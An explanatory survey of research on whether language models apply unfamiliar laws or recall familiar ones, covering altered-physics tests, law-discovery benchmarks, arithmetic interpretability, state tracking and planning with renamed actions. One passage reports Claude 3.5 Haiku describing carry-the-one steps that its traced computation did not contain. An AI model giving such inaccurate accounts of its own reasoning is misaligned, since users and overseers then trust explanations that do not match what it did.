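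Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went through every world five times, for a total of 45 trials. The prompts never state the law. The model first reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, such as "a block stops the instant the pull on it ends", and proposes rules that explain them. It then rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, uses them to predict the outcome of five new situations, and checks its work for errors. Each task runs in a new session, where the model sees only its own earlier answers.

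Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded the answers against criteria Zhang had fixed in advance. They disagreed so often in every world that a human audit had to settle the disputed cases. A trial passed only if the rules, the rewritten rules and all five predictions were acceptable. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be concise and show how they depended on each other. The final review didn't count towards the result.

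| World | Claude Opus 4.7 passes | GPT-5.5 passes | Gemini 3.1 Pro passes | Total passes | Trials with all predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

In the F = mv world, the models predicted far better than the pass rate suggests. They never reverted to Newton's law in their 45 numerical predictions. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in every trial but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised.

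Zhang says Gemini failed the first task four times because it reverted to F = ma. But in three of those four trials, Gemini then made only correct predictions from its own rules, which is hard to explain if those rules were Newton's. The grading may have caused the failures instead. Zhang banned words such as "mass", "inertia" and "gravity" from the rules to stop models from importing textbook answers, so a rule would fail even if it mentioned inertia only to deny that it exists.

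The results for Aristotle's mechanics are harder to interpret, because the twelve observations are all true of our world. An iron ball reaches the ground before a dried pea, and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. Newton's laws also explain these observations when friction and air resistance are taken into account, so a model that gives a Newtonian explanation hasn't contradicted the evidence. One of the five situations is a feather in a chamber without air, and the accepted answer is that no such chamber can exist. Aristotle believed that, but nothing in the observations implies it. This world therefore tests whether a model recognises a historical doctrine as well as whether it can reason from an unfamiliar law.

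### Right direction, wrong amount

Decay World produced the clearest errors. Of the 60 numerical predictions, four per trial, 37 were correct and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong amount. Zhang concludes that the models' qualitative intuition is strong but that their calculations revert to standard physics.

The perfect record on direction is not very impressive, because everything in this world shrinks. The 23 wrong amounts are more informative. According to Zhang, the most common cause was that the model treated energy as the thing that decays and worked out the other quantities from it. For a pendulum that starts with a swing of 10 degrees, the correct answer after 30 seconds is

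10 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.4 degrees.

A pendulum's energy is roughly proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy lost 1 percent per second, the swing would lose only about half a percent, and after 30 seconds it would be

10 × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 8.6 degrees.

The model accepted the new law but applied it through a familiar relation that doesn't belong there. If it had simply recalled an answer, it would have said 10 degrees, because an ordinary pendulum without friction would still swing that far. The observations rule out this use of the relation, since the figures for a spring's amplitude, a cup's temperature and a top's spin all work out at 0.99 per second. If energy were what decayed, the temperature would fall about twice as fast, in percentage terms, as the spin.

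The orbit question is less fair. The observations include a slow decrease in the radius but not its rate. The expected answer for an orbit of 1 metre after 60 seconds is 0.55 metres, which is correct if the radius shrinks by 1 percent per second. A model could reasonably apply that rate to the marble's motion instead, with gravity working as usual. The radius of a circular orbit is proportional to the square of the angular momentum, so the radius would then shrink by about 2 percent per second and end up at 0.30 metres. Some of the 23 errors may come from such reasoning.

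The score of zero is also due in large part to the all-or-nothing rule. If a model gets each numerical prediction right 62 percent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all four right only about 14 percent of the time, or in about two trials out of 15, even if the rest of its work is perfect. Eight of the trials had already failed at the first task, most often because the rules didn't apply the same rate to every kind of system.

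The graders also made mistakes. In 16 of its 18 verdicts on the disputed Decay World cases, OpenAI's model cited a banned word that didn't appear in the answer or flagged a word that wasn't on the list. The human audit could correct these errors, but it covered only the cases where the two graders disagreed, so any errors they shared remain in the results.

### Reading a wrong answer under a changed law

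Zhang's study shows that a failure can have many different causes. Suppose a prompt states that F = mv and asks how fast a 2 kg block is moving after a 10 N force has acted for three seconds. If the model answers 15 m/s, as Newton's law predicts, it probably recalled that law instead of using the stated one. An answer of 20 m/s suggests that it misread the rule and multiplied force by mass. An answer of 4 m/s fits neither explanation and is probably a division error. A model that correctly answers 5 m/s can still fail if the grader objects to its wording. Listing the wrong answers would separate most of these cases, which a pass rate combines.

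Experiments in logic provide better evidence that recall can interfere. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, gave 11 models arguments whose conclusions were true or false in the real world. For instance, the argument "all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese, so all felines are Siamese" is valid, but its conclusion is false. Accuracy averaged 72 percent when the argument agreed with ordinary knowledge and 58 percent when it conflicted, although the prompt told the models to use only the premises.

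Adding steps to the argument didn't widen this gap, so the length of the reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. The kind of logic mattered more. The gap was small for simple "if A, then B" arguments but exceeded 30 percentage points for some that involved negation. When the researchers asked whether the conclusion was believable before asking about the logic, the gap fell to 7 points, so the models could do some of the reasoning they had failed at before. Most of the models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

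Joishy and colleagues could measure the effect of the conflict because they had matched arguments without it. Zhang's study lacks a comparable control, such as a world with ordinary physics but the same banned words and grading, so some failures may come from the format rather than the unfamiliar law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes one. Its first scene is a room with three balls that obey ordinary mechanics, and each of the other 14 scenes changes one law. If a model failed in the ordinary room too, its failures elsewhere would be weak evidence about whether it can set aside familiar physics. Researchers need the same kind of control when they rename the actions in a planning problem.

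### Finding an unknown law by experiment

Zhang chose the observations for the models, but other tests let a model run its own experiments in a simulated world, so it also has to decide what to measure. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), NewtonBench, by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. A task counts as solved mainly when the model's equation is equivalent to the hidden one. In one task, gravity falls with distance as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². Doubling the distance then cuts the force to 35 percent of its original value, not 25 percent, so two careful measurements are enough to rule out Newton's law.

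Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that leading models solved about 30 percent of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that a little noise in the measurements halved their performance. They also note that NewtonBench keeps the general form of each law. A model can therefore do well by recalling the form and adjusting an exponent, without discovering much.

Their own test has 22 worlds with stranger physics, including invisible particles, forces that change over time and extra dimensions. The model places particles, observes how they move, then submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts their paths. It has to do well on both to pass. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent. With five attempts at each world, Claude Opus 4.7 solved half the worlds at least once and GPT-5.5 solved 36 percent.

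As with the networks that predicted orbits, accurate forecasts didn't guarantee that a model had found the law. GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction error but not the highest score for its explanations. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. The difference in explanation scores, 0.59 for GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Claude, is weak evidence for this because it is within the margin of error. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while Claude's kept improving up to 16.

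Many failures in these worlds had little to do with recalling the wrong law. In one example, the model missed a force that varied over time because it took measurements at too few moments, a mistake that a person who knew no physics could also make.

The most recent results separate recall from discovery more directly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added new terms to 118 published formulas from six sciences. The models had to find each altered law by querying a simulator. Huang and colleagues had first checked which of the original formulas each model could write down from a list of the variables alone.

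This knowledge helped the models find the familiar part of the law but not the new part. They recovered at least the published form 92 percent of the time for the 11 formulas that all fourteen models knew, compared with 61 percent for the 46 that none knew. They recovered the complete altered law only 12 to 13 percent of the time, whether or not they knew the original. In a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all fourteen models found the textbook formula, but none found the added structure.

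A test that gave full credit for the textbook formula would have missed this difference. The average was low, but results varied widely between models. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 percent of all tasks and in 39 percent of the tasks where no model knew the published formula, so it can find structure that it didn't recall. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a complete law.

A model can miss the new terms even if it looked beyond the formula it remembered. The simulator adds noise based on real data, and the number of queries is limited, so a term with a small effect may be hard for anyone to detect. Giving the same tasks to human scientists, or to a program that searches systematically for formulas, would show how many of the terms the model missed could be found from the data.

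## Arithmetic done by many small rules

To answer a physics problem, a model must choose the right law and also calculate the number. It can work through the arithmetic in written steps, much as people do on paper, but if it has to answer at once, it must get from "226 − 68 =" to "158" in a single pass through its layers.

### Finding the neurons that calculate

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four open models that do arithmetic. They concentrated on Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. With numbers up to 300, it gets 97 percent of additions and 96 percent of subtractions right.

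The researchers gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one component with its output on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. If 158 became less likely or 38 more likely, the component affected the answer. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, the *feed-forward layers*, which process each position in the text separately, then produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the correct answer kept 96 percent of its normalised score.

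A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron computes one number from the layer's input, and the larger that number is, the more strongly the neuron promotes a fixed set of outputs. For each arithmetic operation, 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5 percent), or 3,200 in total, were enough to produce correct answers.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range. Another responds when the result is divisible by 8, and a third responds when the two numbers are equal and promotes 0. Some neurons depend on just one of the two numbers and seem to pass information to later layers.

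A program compared the neurons with a list of such rules and found a match for 91 percent of the neurons. The criterion was easier to meet for broad rules. For a neuron to match a rule that covers 1,000 prompts, at least 600 of the 1,000 prompts that activated it most had to fit the rule. That much overlap is strong evidence when the rule is narrow, but "the first number is even" covers half of all prompts, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50 percent by chance.

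### How partial rules pick out one sum

Suppose a model has to add 147 and 88 using three rules of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Each rule adds one point to every number that fits it.

| Candidate | Between 220 and 250 | Ends in 5 | Remainder 1 when divided by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 235 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 238 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
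| 245 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 265 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Each rule can be applied without computing the sum, yet only 235 satisfies all three. The range follows from adding roughly 150 and roughly 90, the last digit from 7 + 8, and the remainder from the remainders of 147 and 88, which are 0 and 1.

In a real model, hundreds of neurons contribute to the answer with different strengths, so losing one rarely matters. But if the remainder rule failed in this example, 225, 235 and 245 would tie, and the model might be wrong by exactly ten. Such errors would follow a pattern, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a physics question may have used the right law but made an arithmetic error.

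### Removing the rules

To check that the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons assigned to one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other prompts. They also disabled, for each prompt, neurons from several of the rules that applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

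The rule labels therefore predict which neurons are needed for a given problem. But a more orderly algorithm could produce the same result, since its parts might also be active only for certain numbers. The knockouts are good evidence against pure memorisation of whole sums, but weaker evidence that the rules aren't parts of a single algorithm.

In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

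Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps. The model acquired its final set of rules gradually. In every copy, disabling 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so they found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. However, even the finished model got only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right on these prompts, and a model that adds reliably may have developed differently.

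### Numbers on a dial

Two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, look more orderly in the account of Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied sums of numbers below 100, and also included Llama3.1-8B. They found that the models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by pairs of values

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

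Each pair is a position on a dial that completes one turn every T numbers. On the dial with T = 10, the number 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Turning the dial from 6 by another nine places takes it past 0 to 5, the last digit of 95. In terms of angles, this uses the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar one for the sine.

The dial with T = 100 would give 95 by itself if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that dial, so a little noise would make 95 look like 94 or 96. On the dial with T = 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. The model can take the approximate size from the T = 100 dial and the last digit from the T = 10 dial.

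To test whether the models use the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for one number with values rebuilt from the dials and the number's size alone. In GPT-J, this had 86 percent of the effect of inserting the full activations, compared with 37 percent for a polynomial fit. The dials for the sum appear to form in layers 14 to 18, and later layers convert them into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that those layers use the trigonometric identity to combine the two numbers, but they could not find that step in the model. The dials for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the dials captured less of what the model used than a generic statistical summary of the same activations did.

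The two studies may be describing many of the same neurons. A neuron that reads the dial with T = 10 is most active for sums with a particular last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would have classified it as a last-digit rule. Other rules fit the dials less well. For example, none of the four dials tracks the remainder after division by 7.

In 2025, Anthropic traced a similar division of labour in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another applied the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

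The memorised fact is narrow, but the model also used it outside arithmetic exercises. One text cited volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year became 1998.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The traced computation did not include these steps. Claude's training text contains many explanations like this, and learning to give them is separate from learning to add. When a model produces the answer to a physics problem in one pass, a sensible explanation from the model is equally weak evidence of how it got that answer.

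### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Many problems require a model to apply a series of changes and work out where everything ends up. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100.

Li and colleagues found no evidence that the networks use the obvious method of updating the order one move at a time. Some of the networks instead seem to combine neighbouring moves. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Together, the two moves put the first cup last. A network can merge moves into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, so seven rounds cover 128 moves. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

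Other networks first compute the *parity* of the shuffle, which is whether it amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. Starting from ABC, an even number of swaps can only produce ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number can only produce the other three orders. Counting the odd moves therefore rules out half the possible orders without tracking any individual cup. These networks then find the right order among the remaining three by merging moves, much as the first group does.

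The evidence comes from inside the networks. In the second group, linear probes could read parity from the early layers, and some attention heads attended mainly to odd moves. The first group had no such heads. Patching activations from one sequence into another also produced the pattern expected for each algorithm. Li and colleagues point out that a network that uses the algorithm must show these patterns, but a network could also show them for other reasons.

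Both groups were essentially perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, then failed abruptly. The purely associative networks generally stayed accurate for longer. The difference was clearest in five GPT-2 models trained on progressively longer sequences. After training on 25 moves, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two associative ones could go on to 50.

The parity heuristic is always correct, and the networks that used it could still predict parity at lengths where they got the full order wrong. The errors came from their procedure for working out the rest of the order, which Li and colleagues describe as brittle, so a method can generalize badly even when its heuristic is reliable.

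The abrupt failure of the associative networks also shows that a good algorithm doesn't guarantee good performance at every length. Twelve layers could in principle merge 4,096 moves, far more than these networks managed, so depth alone doesn't explain the limit. Chance played a large part in which algorithm a network learned. Changing only the order of the training data could change the algorithm, much as identically trained copies of BERT handled swapped subjects and objects quite differently.

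### A board game played by local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report that Vafa and colleagues connected with their own results, studies an eight-layer network that predicts legal Othello moves from a list of earlier moves. One of the network's rules is roughly "if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is often right because a move flips the discs it traps. When it is wrong, other rules in later layers usually correct the error.

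A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and 1,036 arrangements of discs make some move legal. The researchers found neurons that detected about three quarters of these arrangements almost perfectly. Disabling one such neuron in the middle layers typically lowered the probability of the move that its arrangement makes legal by only about 1.5 percent. Their best guess was that the network has no single algorithm, though they could not rule one out.

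A reader's comment on the post disputes this reading. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks, one square and direction at a time. If a computer ran all the checks at once, someone who saw only the individual checks might think they were unrelated rules. On this view, the rules amount to an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them.

Symmetry offers a way to test whether a network follows a short program. Such a program would treat every corner of the board alike, so the network should have a matching rule for each rotation and reflection. If it detects a line of discs in one corner but misses the mirror image in another, it probably learned its rules one by one from the training games.

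### When a bag of rules works as a general mechanism

Addition shows the same ambiguity more clearly. The remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 identify every whole number from 0 to 1,000. The sum 147 + 88 has remainders of 4, 4 and 1, and 235 is the only number in that range with all three. A network with one set of neurons for each remainder would look like a bag of heuristics, since no neuron adds the numbers and the neurons' outputs are combined in no particular order. But it would be a general mechanism for sums up to 1,000, because those outputs depend on the two numbers in the same way that the sum does, so it would get every sum in that range right.

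Given 700 + 536, however, the same network would answer 235, which is 1,001 too low. This happens even though every rule works properly, because 235 and the correct sum, 1,236, both leave remainders of 4, 4 and 1.

The main objection to relying on heuristics is that rules that together handle every familiar case may fail on a new one. Nikankin and colleagues argue that no heuristic for arithmetic is likely to cover all possible results. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 1,500, so larger numbers need new neurons. School addition also relies on memorised facts, such as 7 + 8 = 15, but it works for numbers of any length because it reuses the same facts in every column.

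A model that writes out its working can also split a long sum into short ones that its neurons handle reliably, so it may solve sums that are too long for a single pass. Any network of fixed size can handle only so much input in one pass, so failure on a very large problem doesn't by itself show that the network uses heuristics.

The post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* goes further and proposes that neural networks consist entirely of simple, local rules. In this view, networks generalize by combining the rules in ways that did not occur in training, and even search and planning are built from such rules. The post more tentatively suggests that learning more rules and better ways to combine them would be enough for general intelligence.

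The post concedes that some versions of this idea are impossible to refute, because a large enough bag of rules can reproduce any behaviour. It also notes that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, which biases the evidence. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela represents future moves and that these representations are crucial to its choice in some positions. That seems to count against the idea, but the post allows that look-ahead could itself be made of heuristics.

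If any mechanism can be built from heuristics, then mechanisms and heuristics don't differ in kind, and calling a network a bag of heuristics does little to predict where it will fail. To predict that, we need to know what range of inputs each rule covers and whether the network reuses it. For example, the remainder network and school addition both consist of small memorised rules, and we can tell them apart only by testing sums above 1,000.

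### Errors that people share

Another reply is that people reason by heuristics too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite earlier work in which people who could state the rule for even numbers still sometimes called 798 odd. Many who answered correctly said 798 was "less even" than 400.

Their own study gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. The answer is still north. People got 64 percent of such questions right when they were about distant places and 58 percent when they were about nearby things such as a painting, although distance doesn't change the answer. Models tended to do worse on the same types of question as people did. For Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized Google model, accuracy across question types had a correlation of 0.89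 with human accuracy.

Studdiford and Lupyan then disabled attention heads in this model. Disabling heads that responded to content, such as the change from a painting to a mountain, reduced its resemblance to people much more than disabling heads that responded to the relation, such as north or south. They conclude that pattern matching produces the humanlike answers. But disabling the content heads also reduced the model's accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage.

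Some of the human errors may also come from reasonable readings of the question. In one scenario, food is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people have to say whether the food gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, which 79 percent gave when the food was coffee but fewer than 1 percent gave when it was stew. This near-unanimity about the stew suggests that people assumed Ali was about to heat it.

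The comparison is a fair warning against a double standard, because if sensitivity to irrelevant content proved that models don't reason, it would prove the same about people. But the same questions can be hard for different methods, so the comparison doesn't show that people and models share a mechanism. The most accurate models also matched the human pattern of errors less closely. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, compared with 71 percent for people. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models are still matching patterns, only more suitable ones, but they did not examine the models' internal workings.

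## Planning when the actions have meaningless names

Questions about Chicago or a pan of stew draw on everyday knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much a model's answer depends on familiar words. Planning tasks make this easier to test because the prompt states every rule, so researchers can replace each familiar word with a meaningless one without changing the problem.

### Three blocks and four actions

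In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. The *state* is the list of facts that are currently true, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". A block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true beforehand, and *effects*, which change the state.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
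|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table, the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is clear and on the table, the hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x, y is clear | x is clear and on y, y is not clear, the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is clear and on y, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, y is clear |

Suppose block C is on block A, A and block B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that moves C to the table and then stacks A on B has achieved half the goal, but it has to take A off again because it can't pick up B with A on top. Building the tower from the bottom takes six actions. The accompanying table lists them with ordinary names and with random ones.

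| Step | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | xq7 w1 o3 |
| 2 | put down C | mf2 w1 |
| 3 | pick up B | k9d p8 |
| 4 | stack B on C | vt4 p8 w1 |
| 5 | pick up A | k9d o3 |
| 6 | stack A on B | vt4 o3 p8 |

The prompt for the renamed task still contains all the rules. The rule for picking up a block now reads "to k9d x, you need r5 x, j2 x and z0, and afterwards h6 x is true and the other three are false."

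A program can check either plan by applying the actions in order. The plan fails if an action's preconditions are false when the program reaches it, or if the goal is false at the end. The program accepts any plan that works, and nobody has to judge the wording of an answer.

A *classical planner* is a program that searches the reachable states for one that satisfies the goal. It compares names only to see whether they match, so it solves the renamed task as easily as the original. Renaming is therefore an invariance test. A model that writes "put down" after "unstack" because the two often appear together in text loses that cue when the actions are renamed.

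But renaming also makes the rules harder to read. Random strings are easy to confuse, and the model has to keep looking up what each one does. A person working from the renamed rules would probably make more mistakes too. A lower score shows that the names helped the model, but not whether they helped it plan or just follow the rules.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known renaming test is in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models. *PlanBench* includes 600 Blocksworld tasks and a version disguised with misleading words, called Mystery Blocksworld. There, picking up a block is called "attack", stacking it is called "overcome", and "C is on B" becomes "object C craves object B".

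GPT-4 solved 34.3 percent of the tasks with ordinary names, 4.3 percent with misleading names and 2 percent with random strings as names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes were more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning, because renaming should not have affected reasoning. In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to write out the state before and after every action. This raised its score with misleading names to 9 percent but hardly changed its score with ordinary names.

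By September 2024, language models had improved on ordinary tasks but not on disguised ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary tasks, while no such model reached 5 percent on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved only 10 percent even when told what each disguised word stood for, so not knowing the meanings was only part of its problem.

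The first reasoning models changed this. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary tasks, 52.8 percent with misleading words and 37.3 percent with random strings. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because the prompts with random strings also used PDDL, the standard formal language for planning tasks, instead of English. The model averaged 40 seconds on ordinary tasks and 111 seconds on those with random strings. A classical planner solved every task in about a quarter of a second.

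These tasks are small, with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. o1-preview solved only 23.6 percent of 110 larger tasks that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps.

### 360 new tasks in eight domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A domain is a set of rules, such as those of Blocksworld. Other domains involve pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban), running an elevator (Miconic) and making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack). The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans take more than 1,000 steps.

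Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, two examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. For the renamed version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, fact and object with a random string. They added Gemini 3.1 Pro in a 2026 revision.

| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
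| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, was the best of three classical planners. It had up to 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu when the names were ordinary and three fewer when they were random, though Gemini used far more computing power.

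Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same score with ordinary names, but Gemini solved 49 more tasks with random names. Like the copies of BERT, the two models scored similarly on familiar questions but differed greatly in how much they relied on a familiar cue.

Small differences are weaker evidence, because each model tried each task only once and some scores rose after the renaming. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall loss of 14 tasks could be partly chance, but GPT-5's loss of 53 and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64 are almost certainly not due to chance. No published renaming test seems to cover a model newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

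### Recognising a domain without its names

In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains but never the other four. For instance, it recognized Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid, although every name was a random string.

| Domain | Recognised | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 |
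| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 |

With random names, the model's total fell by seven tasks both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in those it didn't (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained its high score, the model should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that its ability can't be reduced to recalling domains.

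The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Childsnack and Spanner, which make up most of the second group's total, have repetitive plans that suit language models, so they may be easier to solve under any names. Second, Gemini's public interface shows only a summary of its reasoning, as Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. The model may therefore have recognised a domain without this appearing in the summary.

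A model that recognises a domain can recall a strategy for it, but not the plan itself, because the tasks were new. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. It may well have learned this well-known method from its training text. The method solves every Blocksworld task, whatever the names, so it is a general mechanism for that domain even if the model recalled it.

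*PlanBench* argued that renaming the actions should break pattern matching but not reasoning. By that standard, GPT-4.1 still fails, since after the renaming it solved none of the tasks it had solved before, but Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly passes. The claim that language models in general plan only by matching familiar words is no longer tenable.

Models might still match familiar structures. Replacing names with random strings doesn't change the actions' preconditions and effects, and all eight domains come from a public competition, so the training text probably contains many similar tasks. A stricter test would rename a domain invented for the purpose, with rules unlike those of any published one. However, a model that chooses actions by their preconditions and effects is using what makes a plan correct, and the more situations its patterns cover, the less they differ from a general mechanism.

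### Reading the rules or making the plan

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 still failed many tasks, but they may have misread the rules rather than planned badly. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps by having GPT-4o translate each task from English into PDDL and leaving the planning to a classical planner. This worked for 87 percent of ordinary Blocksworld tasks but only 37 percent of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. The names don't affect the classical planner, so the difference must come from the translation, which suggests that reading can matter a great deal. A much smaller model, trained on feedback from the planner, reached 98 percent on the ordinary tasks and 71 percent on the Mystery tasks.

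In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) changed the names without changing how hard the planning was. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless ones.

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved out of 40 |
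|---|---|
| 0% | 27 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 75% | 15 |
| 100% | 16 |

The shortest plan for each task stayed the same length throughout, so structural difficulty can't explain the decline. Debnath and colleagues also showed that a standard estimate from classical planning can measure this difficulty without solving the task. The estimate assumes that facts, once true, stay true, and adds up the number of actions needed to reach each part of the goal. Its correlation with the length of the shortest plan was 0.89 for Blocksworld and 0.92 for a separate set of disguised tasks.

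With only 40 tasks, the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret, but the overall drop is probably real. The model failed more often because it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions were false. It never refused to answer. A malformed action may be only a copying error, so some of these failures may be weak evidence about the model's ability to plan.

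Misleading names can lower a model's accuracy more than meaningless ones. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 89 percent of Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, 56 percent with random English words and 33 percent with names chosen to mislead it. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 92, 44 and 40 percent under the same three conditions.

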